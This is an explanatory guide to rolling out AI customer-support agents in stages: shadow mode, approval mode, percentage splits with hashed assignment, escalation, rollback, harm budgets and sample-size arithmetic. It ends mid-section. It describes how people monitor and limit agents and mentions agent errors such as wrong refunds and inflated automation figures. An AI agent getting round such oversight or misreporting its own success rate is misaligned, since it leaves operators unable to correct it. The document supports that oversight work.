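# Splitting live requests between AI agents and human staff: how staged deployments are designed, sized and monitored

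## What it means to split live requests between an AI agent and people

An organisation can hand over part of its staff's work to an AI agent by sending the agent a set percentage of incoming requests. Staff handle the rest, and the organisation changes the percentage as results come in. Most of the evidence comes from customer service, with some from hiring, debt collection, sales and medicine.

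A support service that receives 10,000 requests a week might send 500 to an agent and 9,500 to its staff. A request is one unit of incoming work, whether a chat, call, ticket or application. The agent is an AI system that answers requests and can take actions, such as issuing a refund, without a person approving each step. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes agents similarly in its January 2026 framework, as systems that can take actions, adapt to new information and work with other systems to complete tasks for people. An agent can do more damage than a chatbot that only quotes help pages, because it can issue a wrong refund as well as give a wrong answer.

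The agent share in this example is 5% of all requests. *Phased deployment*, a glossary entry by Fini, a company that sells support agents, gives 5 to 10% as a common starting share, so this example is at the low end. The percentage depends on which requests are counted. If only half of the 10,000 requests were eligible, meaning of a type the agent may handle, the same 500 would be 10% of eligible requests.

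The 500 requests form the agent arm of the split and the 9,500 form the human arm. The service will escalate some of the 500, meaning it passes them to staff, when a customer asks for a person or the agent has no procedure for the problem. If the agent's results are bad enough, the service carries out a rollback, which sends new requests to staff again or to an earlier version of the agent. A rollback only helps later customers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that restoring an old configuration does not reverse irreversible effects outside the system. For example, a refund the agent paid on Tuesday is still paid after a rollback on Wednesday, unless somebody has built a procedure for recovering it.

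### From shadow mode to full release

Before a service lets an agent answer customers alone, it can test the agent in shadow mode, where the agent processes real requests but its output goes only to a log. Staff still answer all 10,000 customers, so the service can run the agent on every request, rather than just 500, without putting any customer at risk. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, lists what shadow mode tends to reveal: missing data, fragile connections to other software, needless escalations, and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed.

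Shadow mode cannot show what would happen after the agent's first reply. Suppose a customer writes about a missing parcel. The staff member asks for the delivery address, while the agent, in the log, offers a refund. The customer's next message answers the staff member, so nobody learns how the customer would have responded to the refund. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company releases new software, describes a similar method of copying live traffic to a new version and discarding its responses. The chapter warns that this method does not adequately reveal risk in systems that carry state from one request to the next. Conversations carry state in this way because each message usually depends on the earlier ones.

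*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, treats shadow mode and limited live traffic as separate stages but puts both under a single release gate, with user feedback among the measures. This blurs the difference between them, because users don't receive the agent's answers in shadow mode and so cannot give feedback on them.

In approval mode, the agent proposes each action and a person approves or corrects it before it takes effect. Customers now see answers the agent drafted and receive real refunds, so the company learns something about how customers react and what the actions lead to. But the results reflect the work of both the agent and the reviewer. If a reviewer stops a wrong refund, the customer leaves satisfied and the figures show a success, even though the agent made a mistake. *READY or Not* (2026), which sets out a way to test agents for company workflows,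 evaluates the combined system under a stated policy on when a person reviews, corrects or takes over.

Logging the corrections recovers part of the missing information. The percentage of proposals that pass unchanged is a reasonable first guess at how the agent would do alone, but its accuracy depends on how carefully reviewers check. Fintech News Singapore reports IMDA's warning about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably. Someone who has approved two hundred sound refunds in a row may not read the next one closely. Approval also takes time. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that requiring confirmation of every file edit and command at the software company added delay and friction, and that developers moved to autonomous mode as their confidence grew. Their confidence does not establish that the agent was reliable.

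In a live split, the agent answers its 500 requests without a reviewer, the refunds go out, and the service finds out whether customers accept the answers or come back angry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts passive tests with active, or live, tests, in which a fraction of users go through the new system.

Full release sends the agent every eligible request. It produces the most data, including on rare failures and on behaviour under full load, but it leaves no eligible requests with human staff, so the service can compare the agent only with earlier results. Google advises against relying on before-and-after comparisons, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in a service's metrics. If a support service moved to full release in the same week as a billing error, a before-and-after comparison would count complaints about the bill against the agent.

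The usual advice is to take these stages in order. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in running IT systems, recommends starting with replays of old incidents, followed by read-only shadow mode, supervised actions and a small live release. If unsupported actions rise, it recommends returning to shadow mode. Singapore's framework, in Conventus Law's summary, also recommends rolling agents out gradually and monitoring them in production.

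A live split may not be the right next step for every agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that shadow or approval mode may suit an agent better if it can change records or set off processes elsewhere. That seems right where one wrong action is expensive and permanent, but it means nobody measures how the agent performs unassisted, so the reviewers have to stay. A middle course is to limit what the agent may do as well as how many requests it gets. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to sort an agent's decisions into those a person reviews beforehand, those a person reviews afterwards and those the agent takes alone. Within the same 500 requests, the agent could answer delivery questions by itself while its refund proposals wait for approval.

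### Who gets a request and who finishes it

Splitting live requests means choosing whether the AI agent or a person receives each request first. It differs from escalation, which determines who finishes the request. Many systems called "human in the loop" have only escalation.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, splits requests between an AI agent and its staff. The agent transfers a conversation to a person when the problem lies outside its routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence is low. Nubank also starts new versions of its agents on 1 to 5% of traffic, but those percentages divide traffic between versions of the software, not between the agent and the staff.

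Escalation and splitting protect against different failures. Escalation works only if somebody or something notices trouble. An agent that confidently states the wrong refund deadline does not trigger a low-confidence rule, and a customer who believes the answer has no reason to ask for a person. A split limits the damage whether or not anyone notices. If the agent handles 5% of 10,000 weekly customers, at most 500 a week can get the wrong deadline, whereas all 10,000 could with escalation alone.

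An agent can finish far fewer requests than it receives. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, covering 11,069 chats that an agent handled under staff supervision. The agent resolved 35.0% of them with no escalation. In 12.3% the human supervisor stepped in before any automatic trigger, and in 8.6% an algorithm passed the chat on because it detected frustration or doubt in the customer. Proportions would differ in other services, but if these held in the support service above, the agent would receive 500 requests and finish 175, or 1.75% of the week's work. Staff would be involved in the other 325, so a manager who had planned for them to handle only 9,500 requests would have too few people.

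Escalation also makes the agent's scores harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a team can usually raise customer satisfaction with its agent by transferring hard cases and frustrated users straight to people. A fair comparison therefore counts all 500 requests towards the agent arm, whoever finished them, because scoring only the 175 would judge the agent on its easiest requests.

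The software company Salesforce used both protections when it put an agent on its own help site in autumn 2024. According to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, the first week's rollout covered only 10% of signed-in users and produced fewer than 150 conversations, few enough for the team to review by hand. Customers who wanted a person got one. One early fault was in the escalation itself. When customers mentioned "live chat" while seeking help with a product, the agent treated the words as a demand for a human. This was a nuisance at such a small scale, but a full rollout would have sent the support staff a stream of pointless transfers.

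### The canary release and the online experiment

The practice of starting with a small percentage comes from software engineering, where a canary release gives a new version of a program to a few users before everyone else. *Canary Release* (2014), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, traces the name to the caged canaries that miners carried underground because toxic gas would kill the birds first. According to the entry, companies released software this way for some time under plainer names such as phased rollout. Facebook showed new versions to its own employees first.

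Google defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. In its example, which also fits the support service, a new version fails on 20% of requests, so giving it 5% of the traffic adds one percentage point to the overall error rate. For the service, that means 100 bad answers in a week, compared with 2,000 under a full release. Google cautions that this calculation covers failed requests but not incidents such as a data leak, where even one case may be too many. That caveat matters more for agents than for web pages.

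Splitting live requests also derives from the randomised experiment. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) trace it to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work on agriculture in the 1920s in *SQR*, a paper on how the networking site LinkedIn tests new features. Online companies call it an A/B test. They assign users at random to one of two versions, so that a difference in results comes from the versions, not the users. At the time of the paper, LinkedIn ran more than 5,000 experiments a year and raised the share of users receiving each new version in about four steps on the way to all users.

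Engineers disagree on whether canary releases and A/B tests are one practice or two. Google calls canarying effectively an A/B test. *Canary Release* recommends keeping them apart, partly because a canary should finish in minutes or hours while an A/B test can need days. That gap narrows with AI because a language model can return a fluent, false answer without the error code that a failing web server usually returns. *Canary Deployment for AI Models*, a guide from the makers of the model-management tool MLflow, suggests that a ten-minute stage for a web service might take two hours for an agent built on a language model. Even two hours looks short for customer support. A customer whose problem persists may not write again for days, so a canary for a support agent needs to run about as long as an A/B test.

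### When the fallback is people

Both traditions assume that the old version of the program is still available. Rolling back then means changing a routing rule, and the old version takes the extra load as long as the servers have capacity. Adding staff takes longer. If the AI agent handles 5% of 10,000 requests, a rollback gives staff 500 requests on top of their usual 9,500, which they can probably absorb with some overtime. At higher shares, the service needs people it may no longer employ. McKinsey's *The contact center crossroads* describes high staff turnover and high recruitment and training costs in contact centres, so a centre can lose the staff it needs for a rollback if it stops hiring, even without dismissing anyone.

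Staff also vary in skill, so "as good as staff" could mean as good as the average employee, the best, or whoever is on shift on Sunday night. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of customer support in which an AI assistant helped novices work more like top performers. This implies a skill gap between the two groups, so an agent that outperforms the novices might still do worse than the experts.

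The split also changes the staff's work. They handle the requests the agent escalates, and if the agent takes the simple ones, their remaining work is harder on average. The same review covers a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales staff, in which an AI system generated the leads and people did the persuading. The more skilled staff reported greater motivation, while the less skilled reported stress and lower morale. At Salesforce, support engineers worried about their jobs.

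This makes the human arm an unreliable baseline. Statisticians call it interference when what happens in one arm changes results in the other. Google warns that when two versions of a program share a database or a network, a bad new version can slow the old one down, so comparing them misses part of the harm. In a support service, the shared resource is the staff. If a poor agent escalates too many requests to them, their own customers wait longer, the human arm's results fall too, and the agent looks better by comparison than it should. Google's remedy, which also applies here, is to check each arm against a fixed standard as well as against the other.

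### Limiting harm and learning how good the agent is

A service splits its requests between an AI agent and people for two reasons. The first is to limit the harm a bad agent can do, which favours an agent share near zero because exposure grows with the share. The second is to measure how good the agent is, which favours a larger share because 500 requests a week provide little data, especially when the errors that matter are rare. Xu and colleagues point out that a comparison of two arms is most precise when each gets half the traffic. They write that an experiment run only for measurement should always use an even split, but that it usually cannot start there because something might go wrong.

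LinkedIn solved this by separating the purposes in time. It uses the first small steps only to check for danger, without waiting for statistically significant results, and measures later, at 50%, for at least a week. A support service can copy this order more easily than the 50% share. At that share, its staff would be handling 5,000 requests a week, and a rollback would raise that to 10,000.

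## How a split is built: eligibility, assignment, handover and rollback

A split is a chain of routing rules that a support service applies to each request as it arrives. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a £40 parcel that never came. The service first checks whether the agent may handle this kind of request. If so, it assigns the request to either the agent or the staff queue. If the agent gets the request, it either finishes it or escalates it. The service logs each step and, some days later, whether the customer got the money.

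### Which requests the agent may handle

The eligibility filter usually checks the topic, the language, the amount of money involved, the type of action and whether the customer is vulnerable. The parcel request might pass because missing deliveries are on the agent's list and £40 is below a £50 limit. A request to close a dead relative's account would go to staff. Intercom, a company that sells a support agent, suggests starting with specific high-volume topics or a subset of customers. Google Cloud's *Assign virtual agents to queues* explains how to use a field in the customer records to send a whole group of customers straight to staff. The feature is meant for high-priority customers, but a field that marks vulnerable ones should work the same way.

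Some of this only comes out later. The customer may not mention until the third message that six parcels are missing, so the limit also has to apply during the conversation. AWS's *Use agentic self-service*, part of the documentation for the contact-centre software Amazon Connect, describes security profiles that control which tools an agent can use. An agent whose profile lacks the refund tool cannot pay a refund, however the conversation goes. A £50 cap would have to be built into the refund tool.

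The eligibility filter should run on every request before assignment. If a service assigns requests first and then takes the awkward ones away from the agent, only the human arm still contains awkward requests. Filtering first lets the service compare the agent's requests with only the eligible requests that went to staff.

### Assigning by percentage

Routing software commonly follows this order. In Microsoft's *Configure route-to-queues rules for a workstream*, a rule first tests a condition and then divides the matching work among up to five queues by percentage. Microsoft built the feature for companies that share work between several outside contact centres. Zendesk can divide tickets between groups of staff by percentage, and Google Cloud's *CCAI Platform conversational agent A/B testing* does the same for two versions of an AI agent. None of the three is designed to split work between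 an AI agent and staff, but the mechanism should work if one of the queues belongs to the agent.

AWS's *Flow block in Amazon Connect* describes a more general tool, a block that sends contacts down different branches of a flow. One branch can lead to the agent and another to the staff queue. The software chooses the branch for each contact by drawing a random number from 1 to 100. AWS warns that the actual split may not match the setting exactly. With 4,000 eligible requests and 10% set to go to the agent, the agent would get about 400, usually between 360 and 440.

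The block draws a new number for every contact, so the same customer can land in different arms. If 10% of contacts go to the AI agent, a customer who makes contact three times has a 27% chance of meeting it at least once. This spoils the measurement because, if the agent mishandles a parcel query on Monday and a staff member resolves it on Thursday, both the extra work and the solution count toward the human arm.

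### Keeping a customer in the same arm

Sticky assignment solves this with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number. The number looks random but is always the same for the same text. The service hashes the customer's identifier and uses the last two digits of the result to put the customer in one of 100 buckets, numbered 0 to 99.

Suppose customer 48213 is in bucket 7. When the agent's share is 5% of eligible requests, it handles buckets 0 to 4, so this customer gets staff. When the service raises the share to 10%, the agent also handles buckets 5 to 9, and customer 48213 moves to the agent. Everybody in buckets 0 to 4 stays with the agent, and everybody in buckets 10 to 99 stays with staff. The service doesn't have to store a list of assignments, because it can recalculate a customer's bucket whenever they return.

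Companies that sell tools for gradual software releases refine this method. LaunchDarkly's *How Percentage Rollouts Work* describes hashing the customer's identifier together with the feature's name and a hidden value called a salt. Without the feature's name, the same customers in buckets 0 to 4 would be the first to receive every feature the company tries. LaunchDarkly's example has 100,000 buckets instead of 100, which allows shares well below 1%.

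Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts* recommends using an account identifier when everybody on an account should get the same treatment. That would suit a service whose clients are companies, where three employees may write in about one fault. Cloudflare also warns that the same person can get different results if the identifier is missing. In a contact centre it will often be missing, for example when a customer rings from a number that is not on file. The simplest remedy is to make unidentified customers ineligible, but the operator then learns nothing about how the agent does with them.

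According to Optimizely's *Ensure consistent visitor bucketing*, the same users keep a feature when a company increases traffic, but a company that decreases traffic or otherwise reconfigures a running test needs to store each user's assignment. Under the simple bucket rule above, cutting the agent's share from 10% to 5% returns buckets 5 to 9 to staff, and a later increase sends the same people back to the agent. If a service cuts the share because the agent is doing harm, the cut has to override any stored assignments that would keep existing customers with the agent.

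### Handing over and keeping the log

In Amazon Connect, the agent ends its part of a conversation by calling one of two tools, Complete or Escalate. AWS shows how a company can replace the standard Escalate tool with one that also records the reason, the customer's intent and mood, and a summary of up to 500 characters. This saves the customer from explaining the problem again. But the agent writes the summary, so if it has misunderstood the problem, it passes that misunderstanding on to the staff member. Google Cloud's *About virtual agents* says that staff can see the customer's earlier chat with the agent, which lets them check for such mistakes.

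If the agent hands back control and neither tool is recognised, AWS suggests in its instructions either disconnecting the contact or routing it further. Sending the contact to the staff queue is safer, because disconnecting would cut off a customer when something unexpected has happened.

The log has to record both where the percentage rule sent a request and who took it, because the two can differ. In Microsoft's software, for example, a request can end up elsewhere if its queue overflows. If the staff queue overflows every Monday morning and the surplus goes to the agent, the agent arm will include extra Monday-morning requests that were not randomly assigned to it. Microsoft's diagnostics show which rule applied and which queue it picked, so a service can find these cases and set them aside.

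For the parcel request, a useful log entry would record the customer's bucket, the result of the eligibility check, the intended arm, the first handler, every action taken in other systems, the reason for any escalation and the agent's version. The service adds the outcome later. If the customer writes again on Thursday about the same parcel, the service should link that message to Monday's entry and record a false resolution. Sticky assignment sends the second message to the same arm as the first.

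### How much of the work the agent does

The percentage in the routing rule can be much larger than the agent's part of the total work. Suppose that 40% of the service's 10,000 weekly requests are eligible, that the service assigns 10% of those to the agent, and that the agent escalates 30% of what it gets:

- Eligible requests: 40% of 10,000 = 4,000
- Requests that start with the agent: 10% of 4,000 = 400, or 4% of all requests
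- Requests that finish with the agent: 70% of 400 = 280, or 2.8% of all requests

Staff receive 9,600 requests directly that week and another 120 that the agent escalates, for a total of 9,720. Although the agent is "at 10%", staff workload falls by less than a tenth.

The same multiplication gives the maximum. Even if the agent received every eligible request, it would start 40% of all requests and finish 28%, and staff would still be involved in 7,200 a week. The service can only get the agent to finish more by widening the eligibility filter or by getting it to escalate less. Both change the risk in a way that raising the percentage of eligible requests sent to the agent does not. A wider filter brings in kinds of request on which nobody has yet tested the agent.

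With sticky assignment, the share of requests can also differ slightly from the share of customers. Ten buckets contain about 10% of customers, but a few people who write every day can push the share of requests above or below that.

### Random, confident or chosen

A percentage rule assigns at random. Two other rules are common in practice, and both make the agent's results harder to read.

The first is based on the agent's confidence. AWS's *Amazon Connect now supports branching of flows based on Lex confidence scores* (2022) describes this for Lex, Amazon's tool for building chatbots. When the score is high, the company can offer self-service at once instead of asking more questions or transferring the customer. This is a sensible safety measure if the agent is more likely to be right when its confidence is higher. However, such a score may only measure whether the software has recognised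 the request, not whether it will solve the problem.

As a way of comparing the agent with staff, confidence routing fails badly. Take 4,000 eligible requests, half of them easy and half hard, with these invented resolution rates:

| | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 95% | 90% |
| Hard requests | 65% | 50% |
| What the service sees under random assignment | 80% | 70% |
| What the service sees if the agent takes only the easy ones | 65% | 90% |

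The agent is worse than staff on both kinds of request. Random assignment correctly shows it ten points behind. Confidence routing makes it appear 25 points better, because staff are left with all the hard requests.

A service can get most of the safety and a fair comparison by making confidence part of the eligibility filter and then randomly assigning the requests that pass. In the example, it would compare 90% with 95% on easy requests and learn that the agent is slightly worse on them. The drawbacks are that the agent has to score every request, including those that then go to staff, and that the service still learns nothing about hard requests.

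The other rule lets customers choose whether to use the agent. Google Cloud's software can let them skip it by clicking a button in web or mobile chat, or by pressing a key on a phone call. In the first week at Salesforce, customers who had access to the agent chose whether to use it. People who choose an agent probably differ from people who don't. They may have simpler problems, be more patient with software, or be writing late at night. The direction of the bias is harder to guess than with confidence routing.

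Customers also need to know that they have a choice. In Google Cloud's chat window, only the name and avatar distinguish the agent from a human. If a company gives the agent a human-sounding name and leaves out the button, customers have little choice.

Here too, the service can fix the problem by choosing at random who gets the offer, then comparing everyone who got it, including those who declined, with everyone who didn't. Suppose 60% accept, and average satisfaction is three points lower in the group that got the offer. If the offer made no difference to those who declined, the whole difference came from the 60% who accepted, and accepting lowered their satisfaction by an average of 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points.

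### Learning when an agent may act alone

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a confidence rule that the company T-Tech built from its staff's decisions. The rule applies to single steps within a conversation. The agent continues while its confidence is high, hands a step to a person when its confidence is low, and resumes where the person left off. One staff member can supervise several conversations at once.

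In the first phase, logging, the company recorded everything staff did in the support software for a week or at least one business cycle, along with the last 30 chat messages and what was on the screen. It used these records to train a fairly small language model to predict the next action. In an offline test, this model predicted the exact action 65% of the time, compared with 33% for the best of several general-purpose models from 2025 that were given only a prompt.

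The copilot phase is a form of approval mode. The model moves between screens on its own, but a person must accept or correct each critical action, such as sending a message or closing the chat. Over one week, staff accepted 92% of proposed transfers to another colleague, 87% of clicks and 85% of closures, but only 51% of messages. Each correction also became training data. When the company added 40,000 corrected steps to 170,000 ordinary ones, accuracy on the kind of step staff had rejected rose from 15% to 26%, while accuracy on ordinary steps barely changed.

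For the third phase, selective automation, the company trained a second model, called a critic, on the record of acceptances and rejections. The critic takes the situation and the proposed action and scores from 0 to 1 how likely staff would be to accept the action. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent acts; otherwise a person decides. The company sets the threshold so that staff would have accepted a target proportion, such as 90%, of the actions that pass it. At first a person still reviews the last step of every conversation, and the company tracks how often that person refuses to close the conversation. After that, whole conversations can run unattended.

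The critic's quality depends on the staff decisions it learned from. Borovkov and colleagues analysed 9,370 rejections from four days and estimated that 37% of the rejected suggestions were acceptable. Staff had rejected these because they wanted softer wording or an extra check that the procedure didn't require. About 43% of the rejected suggestions were real mistakes by the model, such as closing a chat too early. Needless rejections teach the critic to reject too often, which reduces automation somewhat but does little harm. Careless approvals are more dangerous because they teach the critic to let mistakes through, but the analysis covered only rejections.

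In an offline test, the critic had a precision of 75%, against 71% for using the first model's own confidence alone. At face value, staff had rejected a quarter of the actions the critic would have let through. Some of those actions were acceptable, and a stricter threshold would let fewer through, but the paper gives no precision figure from live operation to compare with the 90% target.

The live results come from randomised tests on customers. In the main test, which ran for seven days with about 15,500 customers in each group, average staff time per customer fell 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. A second test measured the company's gain from dropping the human check on the last step. Staff time fell from 188 to 150 seconds, which the paper reports as a 25% reduction, though its own figures give 20%.

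The agent completed 45% of sessions without staff involvement, but that figure probably overstates its success. If a customer stopped replying, the company counted the session as automated after a time limit and treated any later message as a new session. A customer who gave up, or who came back the next day with the same problem, could therefore count as a success. The paper also contradicts itself on what the agent may do alone. Its method lets the agent send messages that the critic approves, while its ethics statement requires explicit human approval for messages to customers. If the ethics statement is right, it is hard to see how 45% of sessions ran without staff.

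Trained evaluators scored the accuracy of sampled chats from 0 to 100 without knowing which group they came from, and found no statistically significant difference. Borovkov and colleagues don't publish the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the test ruled out a loss of one point or of five. Still, the design avoids the problem in the table above, because the company assigned customers at random to the old or new way of working and applied the confidence rule only inside the new one. The 39% is therefore a fair comparison between two whole systems, even though the 45% of sessions that the agent finished were surely easier than the rest.

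### What a rollback can undo

With hashing, the service rolls back by setting one number, the agent's percentage, to zero or to the last value that caused no trouble. From the next request on, the affected customers go to staff.

A rollback can be limited to certain topics. T-Tech groups its requests by issue and trains a separate pair of models for each group. If a warning measure for one group crosses its limit, the company switches off automation for only that group and returns it to the copilot phase, where people again approve each critical action and their corrections provide data for retraining. A group with too few examples stays in that phase until enough have accumulated. This is less drastic than handing the requests back to staff entirely, and the company keeps learning about the fault, but it relies on reviewers to catch mistakes in the meantime.

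Handover and rollback also require staff to take the requests. Google Cloud recommends assigning at least one person to any queue that has an AI agent, in case the agent fails. Its software can run an agent around the clock, but if no staff are available overnight, the agent cannot escalate requests, and a rollback would leave customers waiting until the next shift begins.

Changing the percentage of new conversations sent to an AI agent does not affect the ones it already has open. In Amazon Connect, an agent keeps a conversation until it completes or escalates it, and can process refunds along the way without going back to the contact flow. The service therefore needs another switch, one that transfers open chats to staff or removes the agent's permission to act. Transferring all open chats at once makes sense if the agent is paying out money wrongly. If its replies have only become too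 long, letting it finish is probably kinder to everyone.

A rollback doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as paying a refund the day before. Staff can correct a wrong delivery address if they find it before the van leaves, but they can't take back one customer's details after the agent has shown them to another. A rollback doesn't cancel the agent's promises either. If the agent told thirty people that their money would arrive by Friday, staff can expect complaints on Saturday unless somebody searches the log for those conversations first.

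Anything the agent has stored also remains after a rollback. It may have written a summary into the customer's record, or a note that it had checked the customer's identity. A false note can later mislead a staff member or the restored earlier version of the agent. If every note is labelled with the version that wrote it, the service can at least find and delete the bad version's notes.

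## How large the agent's share should be

A support service can work out its agent's share from how much harm it will risk, how much evidence it needs, how many transcripts its people can read, or how many requests its staff could take back. These lead to very different shares for the service with 10,000 requests a week. We assume at first that all 10,000 are eligible, so the agent's share of all requests is the same as its share of eligible ones.

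### The harm budget

A serious error is one of a kind that the organisation has defined in advance as harmful enough to count towards stopping, such as a refund to the wrong account. The harm budget is the number of serious errors it will risk before it next decides on the share. The formula is:

expected serious errors = requests × agent share × error rate

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a week, thinks the agent might make serious errors on 2% of the requests it handles, and can tolerate five such errors before its next decision in a week. Then 10,000 × share × 0.02 = 5, so the agent's share should be 2.5%, or 250 requests.

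Google uses the same arithmetic for its canary releases. It admits that the model is crude, but advises against elaborate ones because they need constant tuning. One refinement is still useful, because five errors is only the average. With 250 requests and a 2% rate of serious errors, the chance of more than five is about 38%. To be 95% sure of staying within five, a service should send the agent about 130 requests.

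The budget is a number of errors, so the same budget allows a smaller share in a larger service. A bank with a million requests a week could send the agent the same 250 requests, or 0.025% of the total. At a starting share of 5%, the agent would get 50,000 requests and might make 1,000 serious errors.

The next decision on the agent's share also has to wait until errors have had time to surface. If customers take ten days to notice a missing refund, a first week without complaints is little evidence that the agent handles refunds correctly.

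The error rate in the formula should allow for the chance that the best guess is badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, gives an example from aviation. Suppose 90% of new airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but 10% have one every hundred flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the worse 10%. If the support service is 90% sure that its agent errs on 0.1% of requests but sees a 10% chance that the rate is 10%, the average is 1.09%. If the service tolerates five errors, it can then give the agent about 460 requests, rather than the 5,000 that the best guess alone would allow.

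### What a clean run proves

After n independent requests with no serious error, the service can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no complications from new operations, for series of more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the usual formula for a confidence bound fails when the count is zero.

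For the support service, 250 clean requests put the bound at 1.2%. (Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals uses a threshold of 250 cases.) Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 clean requests, or a little over a week at 500 a week. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, or six weeks. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 requests has only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500, so the first week will probably be clean even if the fault is there.

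A single serious error greatly increases the number of requests needed. With one in n requests, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a claim of 0.1% needs about 4,700 requests. Salako and Zhao (2022) also find, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, that each additional failure calls for significantly more testing.

After a fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the fix changed nothing, than to start again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites this result from a 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright. If the error came at request 100, a fresh start would need 3,000 more clean requests, while keeping the error in the count would need about 4,600.

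An agent's clean record on one kind of request is much weaker evidence about another kind. In an example about autonomous vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting replace only about 120 in a new one. The equivalent figure for support requests is unknown, but a service that adds refunds to an agent that has only answered delivery questions should assume it still lacks most of the evidence it needs.

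Tests before release can estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in a small live share. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even if none has appeared yet, and extrapolates to deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. That test was fairly easy, because the set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and was split at random, so many queries in the 70% closely resembled ones in the 30%. The 2025 paper also assumes that the mix of queries stays the same after release. Such forecasts could justify a lower starting error rate in the harm budget, but I don't expect them to replace live requests.

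### Comparing the agent with staff at an uneven split

Serious errors are rare, but the service also wants to know whether the agent resolves as many ordinary requests as staff do. The number of agent requests this takes is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ k] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the agent's resolution rate, p₂ is the staff's, and k is the number of requests sent to staff for each one sent to the agent. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

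Suppose staff resolve 80% of requests and the service wants to detect whether the agent resolves only 75%. At a 5/95 split, k is 19 and the agent needs about 615 requests. At 50/50, each arm needs about 1,090. The smaller share sends fewer customers to a worse agent, but it takes about nine days to produce a result, compared with a day and a half. If only 4,000 of the 10,000 requests are eligible and the agent gets 500 of those, it needs about 660 requests, because there are fewer staff requests to compare with.

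A small share can cost more in total than a large one. Xu and colleagues describe a feature that lowers revenue by 1%. Running it for two weeks at 10% of users loses more money than running it for two days at 50%, and two weeks at 10% is still too short to detect the loss. This argument applies better to small, steady losses than to serious errors, for which starting at 50% would be reckless.

### How much worse is acceptable

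The agent may still be worse than staff even if the test finds no significant difference. Suppose the agent resolves 79% of 500 requests and staff resolve 80% of 9,500. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.7 percentage points worse to 2.7 better, so the agent could be as good as staff or could leave one more request in every 22 unresolved.

A non-inferiority margin deals with this by setting, before the test starts, the largest shortfall against staff that the service will accept. The agent passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above that shortfall, so the agent in the example would pass with a margin of five points but fail with three.

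Narrower margins require many more requests. If the agent is exactly as good as staff, a 5/95 split needs about 530 agent requests to show that it is within five points of them, 3,300 for two points and 13,200 for one. If the agent receives 500 requests a week, showing that it is within one point would take half a year. This creates pressure to widen the margin once the data are in, so the service has to set it beforehand.

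The width of the non-inferiority margin is a business decision. At LinkedIn, the people responsible for each metric set a limit on how much damage to it they would accept from any experiment in a day. But that limit applies to the whole company, whereas the margin applies to the customers who get the agent. If the agent fails 20 percentage points more often than staff, giving it 1% of requests lowers the overall resolution rate by only 0.2 points, but the customers who get it are still 20 points less likely to have their requests resolved.

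A stage's share of traffic can also be too small to detect the margin set for it. *Counterfactual Invariant Envelopes for Financial UX* (2026) sketches a release plan for a streaming service that handles cryptocurrency, with stages of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The release can leave the 1% stage only if fraud is no more than 1.1 times its usual level. If fraud normally affected 1% of users, detecting a rise to 1.1% would require about 86,000 users in the new arm.

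### How many transcripts people can read

Most of these calculations assume that somebody notices each serious error. Angry customers will report some, but a customer who got a refund by mistake probably won't, so people have to read transcripts.

A reviewer with 25 hours a week can read 300 transcripts at five minutes each, enough to cover all 250 requests in the harm-budget example. In the first week at Salesforce, there were few enough conversations for the team to read them all. At 500 requests, the reviewer has to take a sample. If 100 randomly chosen transcripts contain no errors, they show only that the error rate is below 3%, however many requests the agent handled. If reviewers catch 80% of serious errors, they need to

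review 750 requests with no serious errors found, instead of 600, to show that the rate is below 0.5%.

The hours are usually better spent reading every conversation in which the agent paid money, plus a random sample of the rest. The service should keep the two sets of results separate, because the risky conversations would otherwise make the agent look worse than it is. *READY or Not* uses a more formal method, which searches for the cheapest policy of human oversight that meets the stated limits on reliability and risk, then freezes the policy and tests it on cases not used in the search.

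### Whether staff can take the work back

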